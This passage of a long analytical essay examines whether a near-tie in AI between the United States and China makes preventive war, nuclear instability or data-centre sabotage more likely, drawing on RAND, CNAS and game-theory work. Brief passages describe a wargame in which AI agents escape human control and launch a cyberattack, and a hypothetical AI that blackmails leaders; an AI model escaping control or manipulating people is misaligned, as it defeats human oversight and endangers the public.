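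Chinese officials can learn from this that American AI has made a real advance in codebreaking, but not which systems are at risk or how practical an attack would be. They would have learned from the dates how long the US government had known about the weaknesses, and so how long it might have been able to exploit them. Without these details, a cautious official would have to assume that Chinese systems are at risk, that an attack is practical, and that the US has had plenty of time to carry one out.

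Announcing the discovery also gave away part of its value. The companies urged everyone to move to "post-quantum" cryptography, which does not have these weaknesses, and Chinese banks and ministries can follow that advice as easily as American ones. If the United States had kept the discovery secret and China had learned of it through a spy, it would have looked much more like a weapon.

The statement also points out that "American labs are not the only research labs." Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a Chinese laboratory might well find them too, or might already have. Each government may then be unsure whether the other has the same capability.

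### Would a faster, more open race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in the RAND collection that the arrival of AGI is less dangerous than the uncertain period before it. In this "pre-AGI zone", governments do not know what their rivals can do or how they will react, so they assume the worst. Kreps compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If progress were faster and rivals could observe it, the dangerous period would be shorter. Governments could then use AGI to predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or a new sanction. Each country could run its own system, as long as the two shared some assumptions and testing methods.

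Whether rivals can tell who is ahead depends at least as much on openness as on speed. Kreps assumes that governments and competing companies can see test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, but admits that a state that is open while its rival is secretive may put itself at a disadvantage. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions. Better simulations would not fully solve the problem, because a simulation of a war needs an estimate of each side's strength, which is what the two governments disagree about.

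Brundage argues in the same collection that speed is dangerous in itself. Developers used to hold back some finished models for many months, but outside testing now often lasts only days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did. The same haste could cause military crises. Brundage describes a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other before any human understands what is happening, much as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010. The Cold War rivals had years to set up hotlines and learn each other's limits, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

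Kreps wrote that full AGI was probably 15 to 30 years away, so a faster race might have shortened the period of uncertainty by decades. Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's forecast, so a faster race would shorten that period by far less.

Faster progress also makes intelligence about a rival go out of date sooner. If a rival's AI doubles in capability every 3.6 months, a six-month-old report understates that capability by a factor of about three. Figures on steel production or warships would still be nearly right after six months. Brundage also wants openness, including advance notice of major model releases, so the disagreement is mainly about speed. Brundage has the better case for now, because competition is giving companies more reason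 to hide their progress.

### Hidden arming and mistaken attacks

A government may also be unsure whether its rival has a secret programme at all. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro showed how this uncertainty can lead to preventive war. They studied shifts in power that a state chooses to bring about by arming, whereas in many earlier models power shifted without any state choosing it, as when one economy grows faster than another.

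Suppose a state could spend 10 on a weapon that would transfer 40 from its rival to itself. The rival could prevent this by attacking first, but the rival would then lose 20 and the state 30. If the rival can see the programme, it will attack, because losing 20 is better than losing 40. The state knows this, so it never starts the programme, and there is no war.

If the rival cannot see whether the state is building the weapon, no fixed choice is safe for either government. If the rival never attacked, the state would have a reason to build. But if the state always built, the rival would have a reason to attack, and if the rival always attacked, building would waste money. With these numbers, the only stable outcome is for both to choose at random. The state builds the weapon half of the time and the rival attacks three times out of four, so half of the attacks hit a state that was not building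 it.

Mistaken attacks are more common when the rival loses less by attacking. If it loses 10 instead of 20, the state builds the weapon only a quarter of the time, but the rival still attacks three times out of four, so three-quarters of the attacks are mistakes. Debs and Monteiro applied their argument to the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, which was partly meant to stop weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had.

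Even imperfect monitoring can prevent this. Suppose the rival attacks only when it finds a programme, and the state gains 30 if it builds the weapon undetected but loses 40 if the rival finds out. The state would then lose on average by building if the chance of detection is above 43%.

The argument fits AI quite well, because a rush to superintelligence can look like ordinary commercial work. Sabotage also demands less of the attacker than invasion does. A government that could damage a suspicious data centre with a cyberattack might therefore do so on weak evidence, and in this model it would often be wrong.

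Uncertainty can also make war less likely. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, Bas and Schub argue that earlier models predicted too many wars because they ignored how unsure governments are about future power. A government that keeps revising its forecasts has less reason to treat a sudden advantage as its last chance to fight. Their tests on past power shifts and wars supported this. Bas and Schub study uncertainty about the future balance of power, while Debs and Monteiro study uncertainty about what a rival is secretly doing now, so both arguments can be right.

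### What to reveal, and when

Sharing information about chips, electricity and large training runs would probably do most to help the two countries judge who is ahead. It would make a hidden programme harder to run, and a country can share these facts without losing any advantage they reveal. The two governments could also let a trusted evaluator test their companies' unreleased models and publish the scores but not the methods. METR's work with four American companies shows that an outsider can get this kind of access, though two rival governments would find it much harder to agree on an evaluator.

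Openness about intentions would be less convincing. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that, besides the commitment problem, a government's aims can change when its leaders do. China may also not distinguish between an American company and the American state. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program defeated the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as part of American power.

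The danger of revealing a lead depends on how frightened the rival already is. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that an American takeoff will cut its chance of winning a war from 50% to 10%, and a 50% chance that nothing will change. Under the earlier condition for preventive war, with *d* at 0.9, China attacks if the weighted cost of war is below 0.13. If it learns that the takeoff is real, it attacks at any cost below 0.31, and if it learns that there is no takeoff, it does not attack.

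If the losses from war are 0.2, China stays at peace while it is unsure, but learning the truth has an even chance of making it attack. If they are 0.1, China attacks while unsure, and learning the truth has an even chance of stopping it. Revealing a lead is therefore most dangerous when the rival is worried but not yet ready to fight, and still has time to act before the leader can use its advantage.

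In the late 1950s many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs later showed that it was far behind, and in October 1961 an American defence official said publicly that the United States was much stronger. Some historians think this statement helped persuade the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to send missiles to Cuba the next year.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* similarly concludes that inspections slow the race while both sides are still developing AGI, but become destabilising at the final "breakout" stage, when one side is about to succeed. It suggests that an agreement to share the benefits would reduce this danger, since the loser would have less to fear.

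If the United States published figures on its AI lead only when the lead was small, China would soon learn that silence meant the lead had grown. The two countries would do better to agree now on regular reports, before either knows what they will show. But a government that expected to gain a decisive advantage would have a strong reason to stop reporting, and its rival would have to decide how to respond to the first missing report.

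## Do nuclear weapons remove the danger?

A government that has fallen behind in AI, or can no longer tell whether it has, may still be safe if it can destroy its rival's cities. This depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike, so the number of warheads that would survive an attack matters more than the number a country owns.

In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, described how countries protect their nuclear weapons. The United States spreads its weapons among underground silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks that drive between hiding places. Britain relies entirely on submarines.

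### Why the balance of power might stop mattering

Before 1945, a country usually had to defeat its enemy's army before it could destroy its enemy's cities. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon points out that nuclear weapons removed that step. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it dangerous to invade. However, nobody invaded North Korea between 1953 and its first nuclear test in 2006 either, and its conventional missiles can also reach Seoul, which makes the example a little weaker.

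Fearon compares older conflicts between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares about the outcome matters at least as much as how strong it is.

The condition for preventive war shows how large this effect could be. Let *q* be the chance that a war ends with nuclear attacks on both countries' cities. Let *N* be the harm this would do to each country, as a multiple of everything the two are fighting over. For a sudden shift in power, the condition becomes:

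*p* − *p′* > *a* + *b* + 2*qN*

The left-hand side is at most 1. If leaders think losing their cities would be 20 times as bad as losing the whole stake, a 2.5% chance of nuclear war rules out a preventive attack, even on a rival that is about to become unbeatable.

But *N* depends on the stake. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to destroy it might think losing the race was about as bad as losing its cities. *N* would then be about 1, and the same 2.5% chance would add only 0.05 to the right-hand side. Nuclear weapons therefore deter least in the case Katzke and Futerman worry about, where the government that is behind thinks its survival is at stake.

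### The two arsenals

China had about 620 nuclear warheads in January 2026, up from about 600 a year earlier, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. The United States has about 3,700, about six times as many. More than 1,700 of these are deployed with missiles and aircraft, according to The News, a Pakistani newspaper that reported the institute's figures. China may have deployed up to 34 and keeps the rest in storage.

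China is far below the 80% line in warheads, but it now has more launchers for long-range land-based missiles than the United States. It has also put missiles in more than 100 new silos and is developing a system to warn of an attack. Kristensen and Korda think the aim is to strengthen its ability to retaliate after a nuclear strike.

If an American attack destroyed 95% of China's warheads, China would have 31 left, enough to devastate the United States. A Chinese attack that destroyed 95% of America's warheads would leave 185. If the attacks destroyed 99.5%, China would have three left and the United States about 18. Even if the two countries had equally good AI, China could therefore be more vulnerable, because the same tools would threaten its smaller arsenal first.

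### What AI would have to do

Fearon argues that neither AGI nor superintelligence will end this mutual vulnerability. To escape it, a country would need AI that could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or stop all of them from reaching their targets.

A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, trucks, bombers, silos and hidden stores at almost the same moment. That would take thousands of steps, and no country could rehearse the whole attack on the real target. If a plan had 1,000 independent steps that all had to work, and each worked 99.9% of the time, the plan would succeed about 37% of the time. If each step worked 99.99% of the time, it would succeed about 90% of the time. An attacker could improve its odds by adding spare missiles and sensors. But it would also have to know those odds, and Fearon doesn't see how AI could estimate them reliably without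 a real test.

Even without AGI, the defender can make a disarming attack harder. It can build decoys or choose its plans at random, since AI cannot predict the result of a general's private coin toss. It can also disconnect its command systems from outside networks. A cyberattack that still got through would probably disable those systems only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

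Fearon suggests protecting orders that must travel by radio with both encryption and printed tables of random codes. The tables look more important now that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced weaknesses in widely used cryptography this month. No mathematical advance can break a truly random code if the sender keeps it secret and uses it only once.

A perfect defence would be harder still. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys can travel alongside real warheads. If missiles stopped getting through, a government could hide small nuclear weapons on the seabed or smuggle them into its rival's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, partly because American missile defences worry it. These measures would preserve deterrence, but if police found a foreign nuclear weapon in an American city, the discovery could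 start a war.

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, makes a related argument from computer science in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which Fearon draws on. An attacker has to combine reports from radar, sonar and satellites into a single picture, which is called sensor fusion. The number of possible pictures grows very quickly as sensors and objects are added. If three sensors each detect ten objects, there are about 13 trillion ways to match their reports. Geist argues that no physically possible computer could solve the problem, because there is too little information and too much complexity, and that the defender can make it harder with decoys and AI-designed deception.

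Winter-Levy is not sure he would go as far as Geist. Computers often find good approximate answers to problems they can't solve exactly. But an approximate answer might not be enough here, because a single missed submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

### How AI might do it

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) makes the most detailed recent case against Fearon's view. Pimpale thinks a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive, and that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. A country with a large AI lead could then afford several huge projects at once.

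One project would be a fleet of radar satellites that could spot the faint wakes of submarines and track missile trucks on land. Satellites with lasers could find submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather, and underwater drones would then follow the submarines. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would destroy any missiles that survived the first strike. More accurate missiles could also carry much smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks this might cut the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken leaders' moral objections to it.

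The forecast depends on the cost of stopping a missile. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defence loses. The defence would win if AI cut the price of an interceptor a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold cut would only make the two prices equal.

Even a tenfold fall in costs looks difficult on Pimpale's own figures. Research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending at two rocket companies. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall to between a half and a third of their present level, so a tenfold fall would also require much cheaper manufacturing. Pimpale expects this to some extent, because much of the price of a specialised part pays for design and testing.

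Lalwani and Winter-Levy are more doubtful about the same threats. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. Winter-Levy cites an estimate by Tom Stefanick that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least another 20 years. Missile trucks look more vulnerable, because AI is good at finding patterns in satellite images. But a country can hide its trucks under netting, build dummies or drive the real ones faster.

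Missile defence remains extremely expensive. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

Command systems may be the weakest point. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to threaten them, perhaps by delaying retaliation while the attacker hunts for submarines and missile trucks. America's command network has more than 150 separate systems, so an attacker has many places to look for a flaw, but the defender also has many backups. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the country, and the commander could still open it after a cyberattack on London.

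### Whether defenders have time to adapt

These countermeasures protect a country only if it can introduce them in time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that governments generally take a very long time to change their most important strategic systems, so fast AI progress could let an attacker find weaknesses faster than the defender can fix them. America's next land-based missile is already at least four years late. During a takeoff, decades' worth of ordinary progress could happen in that time.

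Netting and dummy trucks take much less time, and an attacker also needs time to build things. China could see the United States launching thousands of radar satellites and start to respond before they were all in place. But Winter-Levy thinks better analysis of data that a government already collects would be harder to notice. Within weeks, an American agency might become much better at finding Chinese missile trucks, without launching any new satellites.

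A near-tie in AI should make such surprises less dangerous. If China is a few months behind, it can soon use similar systems to test its own hiding places and find flaws in its own networks. China would have less chance to do this if the United States had a large lead, and Pimpale's argument applies mainly to that case. This supports the view that near-equality deters, although China's smaller arsenal leaves it less room for error.

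### When a false belief is enough

AI could cause a nuclear crisis even if it never made a disarming strike possible. Rendall and colleagues warn that unjustified fears of a first strike could make governments quick to use force in a crisis. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller likewise argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula that shows why small errors of belief matter. Let *s* be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of the attack itself. According to the paper, a state strikes only if it expects to gain more than:

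(*I* + (1 − *s*)*D*) ÷ *s*

Suppose *D* is 100 and *I* is 1. A leader who thinks a strike has a 50% chance of success would need to gain 102 to make it worthwhile. The required gain falls to about 12 at 90% and about 2 at 99%. An overconfident adviser or AI system could therefore make a reckless attack look sensible, and nobody could test the estimate before the attack.

Fearon thinks a planned attack of this kind is unlikely, because few political goals would be worth the risk. He is more worried about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike. A government in that position might let junior commanders or a machine decide whether to launch missiles. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal especially to weaker states that are falling further behind. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to retaliate automatically if an attack killed its leaders.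 Such measures make retaliation more certain but also make accidental war more likely.

Strategists also disagree about how complete a first strike would have to be to be worthwhile. Many academics think destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the rest could still devastate the United States. But American policy has long been to limit the damage an enemy could do, on the view that losing twenty cities is far worse than losing two. A government that thinks this way could find an imperfect AI system useful, and its rival would have reason to fear that system.

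### Can anyone set limits on superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues object to Fearon's whole approach. They compare people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. A gorilla could list every threat it knew of and never think of a rifle. Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define an intelligence we can't yet imagine. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Before modern medicine, for example, viruses killed people who had trouble imagining them.

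Fearon anticipates the objection that AI might do anything physics allows, and replies that it proves too much. If it were right, no defence would be worth building, and no government, including one's own, could safely own such a machine. The limits he places on what AI could do are also quite modest. He accepts that AI able to brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders might defeat that country's deterrent, though he thinks nuclear weapons would then be far from the biggest problem.

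The objection is a better reason to doubt Fearon's conclusion than to accept the opposite one. Netting and decoys may well fail against some future systems. But a president would still have to decide whether to believe a superintelligence's prediction of a perfect first strike, with no independent way to check it. Most of Fearon's evidence concerns known weapons and sensors, so his argument is stronger for the next few years than for the period after a fast takeoff.

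### Power transition theory with nuclear weapons

Power transition theorists have never fully accepted that nuclear weapons make equal power safe. *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence* (Kugler and Zagare, 1990) describes the opposing "classical" view that war becomes unthinkable once it would do both sides more harm than they could bear. On this view, equal power is dangerous between countries with only conventional weapons but safe between countries with large nuclear arsenals.

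Kugler and Zagare assume instead that leaders weigh marginal gains and losses, however large the total losses. A leader might still fight to avoid coming out slightly worse, even if both sides would suffer terribly. As in Organski and Kugler's 1980 account, the danger is greatest once the challenger has pulled ahead. At nuclear parity, either peace or war is possible, depending on how dissatisfied the challenger is and how willing the leaders are to take risks.

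It is hard to believe that leaders give so little weight to the loss of their cities. Kugler and Zagare pointed out that every American president since Kennedy had worried about small nuclear advantages. But such worries may lead presidents to buy more missiles without making them any more willing to start a war.

The two views differ on what would happen if AI made China's arsenal vulnerable. On the classical view, this would be dangerous because China could no longer deter an attack. Kugler and Zagare's model implies that American superiority could be fairly safe, provided the United States was satisfied with the existing order. But Kugler and Zagare also criticise attempts to regain superiority, because each superpower had effectively countered the other's earlier attempts, and failed attempts reduce trust.

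*Beyond deterrence* (Kang and Kugler, 2023) presents a later version of the theory, which adds that a nuclear war could start when a dissatisfied nuclear state faces defeat in a conventional war. China could be in that position if it invaded Taiwan and failed.

### What the peace since 1945 can show

Gao Zhikai told 凤凰网 in November 2026 that nuclear weapons make the Thucydides Trap irrelevant to the United States and China. He said the wars Allison studied were all conventional, so their lessons do not apply to two nuclear powers. Gao also said that Allison accepted at Davos this year that nuclear weapons matter, but insisted that the basic logic still holds.

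Gao has a good point about the evidence. All twelve rivalries on Allison's list that ended in war did so before any two rivals both had nuclear weapons. The two most recent rivalries, the Cold War and the rise of reunified Germany, stayed peaceful. If each had faced the 75% risk of war found in the whole list, the chance of peace in both would have been about 6%. But Germany has no nuclear weapons of its own and is an ally of the countries it was catching up with, so only the Cold War tests Gao's claim.

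A longer record gives a similar result. Moul counted six wars between European great powers from 1815 to 1939, or about one every 21 years. If great-power wars had kept starting at that rate, the chance of having none since the Korean War ended in 1953 would be about 3%, so luck alone is a poor explanation for their absence.

Other things changed besides nuclear weapons, though. There were only two superpowers for most of the Cold War, and the Soviet economy never came close to overtaking America's. Kugler and Zagare argue that there may have been no nuclear war simply because the conditions for a major war were absent. They add that people before 1914 could likewise have credited alliances and the balance of power with keeping the peace.

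Even if nuclear weapons have kept the peace so far, they may not keep it forever. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% a year since 1945, there would still have been a 44% chance of avoiding one until now. The same yearly risk would make a nuclear war more likely than not over the next 81 years.

### Room for smaller wars

Two countries that are sure neither will start a nuclear war may feel freer to fight a limited war. Scholars call this the stability–instability paradox. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, but they fought each other in 2025. The number of armed conflicts between states rose from three to six that year, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026).

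In the model in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024), conventional war becomes much less likely when one side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. In the condition for preventive war, if *N* is 20, raising the chance of a nuclear exchange from 0.5% to 5% raises the expected loss from that exchange from a fifth of the stake to twice the stake. If AI made nuclear forces less secure, leaders might therefore avoid small wars they would otherwise have risked, but any war they did start would be much more likely to become nuclear.

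Even if nuclear forces stay secure, the balance of conventional power still matters for limited wars. Gao seems to accept this, because he says peace also requires a Chinese army that the United States believes it cannot defeat. Such an army would be unnecessary if nuclear weapons prevented every kind of war.

AI could change the conventional balance around Taiwan without threatening nuclear submarines. Fearon thinks better targeting might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an invasion. But he expects AI to favour defenders overall once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground or water, where sensors can find them. Cyberattacks might also make both sides more cautious, since neither could be sure its own systems would work. If only one side could break into the other's networks, though, that side might be more willing to attack.

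In a war over Taiwan, each government would have to judge how much nuclear risk the other would accept. China might accept more, since it regards the island as its own territory. But each government might doubt that the other would risk losing a city like Shanghai or Los Angeles over Taiwan. Both could then enter a conventional war believing that the other would stop before using nuclear weapons.

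## Who would have reason to attack, and when?

A near-tie in AI could give either country a reason to attack. The leader might want to keep its lead, and the country behind might fear that it would never catch up. In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) applied the variables that affect the risk of preventive war to AGI and examined three scenarios in which the pressure to attack might lead to war. They judged war unlikely in absolute terms, but thought a country was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

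Burdette and Demelash's reasoning suggests that the country that gets AGI first would have more reason to attack. This is a little surprising, because most arguments about war over AI, including Katzke and Futerman's, involve a frightened China attacking American data centres.

According to research quoted in the newsletter Import AI, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect rapid change and lasting gains for whoever develops it first. A government that holds only one of these beliefs has much less reason to fight. For example, if it expects explosive growth but thinks it can copy the technology within a year, it does better to wait.

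A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, assesses the likelihood of preventive attacks rather than preventive wars. That seems sensible, because a government that wanted to delay a rival's AI programme would probably try a cyberattack or a small missile strike long before an invasion.

### A leader with a monopoly

A country that already has AGI knows roughly what AGI can do, while a country trying to prevent a rival's monopoly has to guess. The country with AGI may also expect to lose less in a war, because it can use AGI to plan its attack and defend itself.

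AGI could make a country willing to start a preventive war by reducing what it expects the war to cost. Suppose the trailing country has a 50% chance of winning a war today, expects this to fall to 10% once its rival has AGI, and thinks war would cost each side 20% of the stake. With *d* at 0.9, the weighted cost is 0.38, which is above the threshold of 0.31, so it does not attack. Now suppose the rival has AGI and a 90% chance of winning, which will fall to 50% when the other country catches up. The shift in power is the same size, but AGI has cut the leader's own cost of war to 5% of the stake, while the other country's remains 20%. The weighted cost is now 0.23, which is below the threshold of 0.35, so the leader attacks.

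These figures leave out nuclear retaliation, which would make war much more damaging for the leader unless AGI could prevent such retaliation. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve that monopoly, though some Americans wanted to. Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and a single air raid could destroy the reactor. China has hundreds of warheads and many data centres, so the raid on Iraq is weak evidence of what the United States might do.

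If the two countries were nearly tied, the first to build AGI would have a monopoly only until the other caught up. If China were eight months behind and the United States needed a year to turn AGI into better missiles and submarines, the monopoly would end before the new weapons arrived. Cyberattacks would be quicker, so a country with a lead of only a few months might use them to sabotage its rival's AI programme.

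A country with a ten-year lead would have little reason to hurry. The most dangerous lead may be a medium one, long enough for the leader to use its advantage but short enough that the advantage will soon disappear. At today's pace of AI progress, an eight-month lead is probably too short for anything beyond cyberattacks. It could be long enough during a takeoff, when eight months might bring several years' worth of progress.

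### A country about to be left behind

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND points out that fear of losing the race is not enough to start a war. A government would also have to decide that force was a good way to deal with the problem, despite the risks. Mueller thinks China might not even want to slow American progress. It could let the United States spend the money and make the mistakes, then steal the results and rely on its own ability to put them to use. Sabotage would then delay the research China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control AGI built by a private company.

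An attack is even harder to justify because a government may have only a forecast to act on until it is too late. CNAS divides the race into four phases, and each gives the two countries different motives.

| Phase | Who has most reason to attack | What might hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Both are pursuing AGI | Neither, unless one is sure it will lose | Forecasts are unreliable |
| One is about to get AGI | The country behind | It may not recognise the moment |
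| Only one has AGI | The country with AGI | The other can still retaliate |
| Both have AGI | Neither, unless one nears superintelligence | Each can answer the other |

CNAS warns that the boundaries between the phases may be unclear if AGI arrives gradually or other countries cannot see it arrive. In a near-tie, the two middle phases might last only a few months. That would leave less time for a deliberate decision to attack, but also for checking whether an alarming intelligence report is true.

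A near-tie between the United States and China would not reassure a country far behind both. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) suggest in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia, which has a weak AI industry, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing the best models or disrupting their development.

### Threatening sabotage to keep a balance

The best-known proposal for preventing a monopoly is "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, first with covert cyberattacks to ruin training runs and, if those failed, perhaps with strikes on data centres. If each government expects this, both should be deterred from trying.

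MAIM would preserve a balance of power by stopping anyone from getting too far ahead. A country would act before its rival's project succeeds, whether or not the rival has attacked anyone. Nuclear deterrence instead relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. The comparison shows that governments do sabotage projects they fear, but Iran could not answer with a nuclear strike.

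They propose an agreed ladder of responses, talks about which kinds of AI project each side would find intolerable, and inspections of data centres, so that governments do not rely on sabotage alone. They also advise countries not to harden their AI projects so heavily that a rival could no longer stop them.

Critics doubt that either side would know when to attack. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but AI improves in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that no single step would clearly justify an attack. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares MAIM with the usual conditions for deterrence, including a clear red line and a credible threat, and finds that it does not meet them.

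Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a suitable red line would be what they call an intelligence recursion, when AI systems do AI research with no people involved. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. They also argue that red lines can be vague. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks might lead to a nuclear response, yet nobody has shut down its power grid with a cyberattack.

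But everyone would notice if the American grid went down, while outsiders might not notice when AI took over a company's research. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could only roughly estimate how much AI had sped up the company's research. A Chinese intelligence agency would know much less, so China could hardly enforce a red line at full automation of research without inspections.

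### Would sabotage work?

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a country that gives up its superintelligence project loses much the same thing as one whose project is sabotaged. A country may as well continue in the hope of succeeding.

Suppose success would be worth 100 to a country, and sabotage would stop its project 80% of the time. The country can still expect 20 from carrying on and nothing from giving up. To deter it, successful sabotage would have to do more than 25 worth of damage on top of ending the project. If sabotage worked 95% of the time, extra damage of just over 5 would be enough. The threat of sabotage therefore deters fairly well if sabotage is very reliable, but badly if it is only likely to work.

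Its reliability is uncertain. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country could rebuild a data centre, move its training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja, writing later, stress that the biggest data centres are too large and too hot to put underground easily, and that most AI companies have weak security. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay published this year, that neither country could hit hundreds of the other's AI sites without using nuclear weapons. Hitting only the few largest might be enough, but it would gain the attacker months rather than years.

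Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even if it did not stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money protecting its project, which would leave less for research. It might also choose safer methods to avoid provoking sabotage. If it continued anyway, other governments would at least know what it intended.

### The risk of escalation

The country that suffered the sabotage might hit back. Wildeford and Delaney note that the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, in which case their threat of sabotage would be a bluff. If they carried out the sabotage anyway, the limited attack could become a much larger war.

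Rehman and colleagues worry about the period before any attack, when each government would watch the other's laboratories closely for a danger it did not know how to recognise. They warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in a passage that Mazarr quotes. Mazarr adds that MAIM would reverse the logic of the Cold War by making it official policy to strike first. Nuclear deterrence kept the peace because neither superpower could gain by doing so.

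Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They argue that governments already spy on each other's AI companies and prepare cyberattacks, so it is better for them to discuss the limits openly. This is partly right, because a government that feared for its survival might resort to sabotage even if nobody had proposed a doctrine for it.

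But their advice not to harden AI projects too heavily would leave data centres open to sabotage by a leader trying to keep its monopoly, as well as by a worried follower. They say less about sabotage by a leader, which Burdette and Demelash consider more likely. If both countries left their projects exposed, the first to reach AGI could easily damage its rival's programme.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), uses game theory to model the race between the two countries. The model mostly predicts mutual sabotage, and preemptive strikes make the race less stable. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. The results suggest that Hendrycks and colleagues may be right about how governments will behave, even if their critics are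 right that such behavior would be dangerous.

A near-tie should reduce the temptation to sabotage. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM argues that neither country would have much reason to attack if both were confident that the gap between them would stay small. The commenter accepts that a takeoff could change this, and suggests that stealing a rival's model might count as a mild form of sabotage, since it would shrink the gap without destroying anything.

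### How players behaved in RAND's exercises

RAND has tested how people with relevant experience might react to AI crises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which the players advised an American president. In the first turn, they learned from intelligence reports that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company said it had already reached what it considered AGI and asked the government for help.

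This is a near-tie, with one country claiming to have AGI and the other perhaps a year away. The players first had to decide whether to believe either claim. Many then wanted to help American companies with investment, looser energy rules or access to government data, some of it secret.

Players disagreed about how far to go, depending largely on how much they valued being first. Those who expected a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, even though it would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. These divisions fit the view that an attack depends heavily on whether leaders expect the first country's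 gains to last.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on another exercise in the series, Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times. It began with a huge cyberattack on the United States from an unknown source. Players wanted completely different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system that had escaped human control. In the second turn, set about a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, so a government that had already retaliated against China would have attacked the wrong target.

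These exercises are better at showing what officials would argue about than at predicting what a government would do. Each lasted two hours and involved ten to sixteen people, who needed no preparation and were free to depart from the usual views of the officials they played. The scenario was written in advance, so no Chinese team could respond to the Americans' choices. The players also knew that a bad decision would not kill anyone.

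### Taiwan

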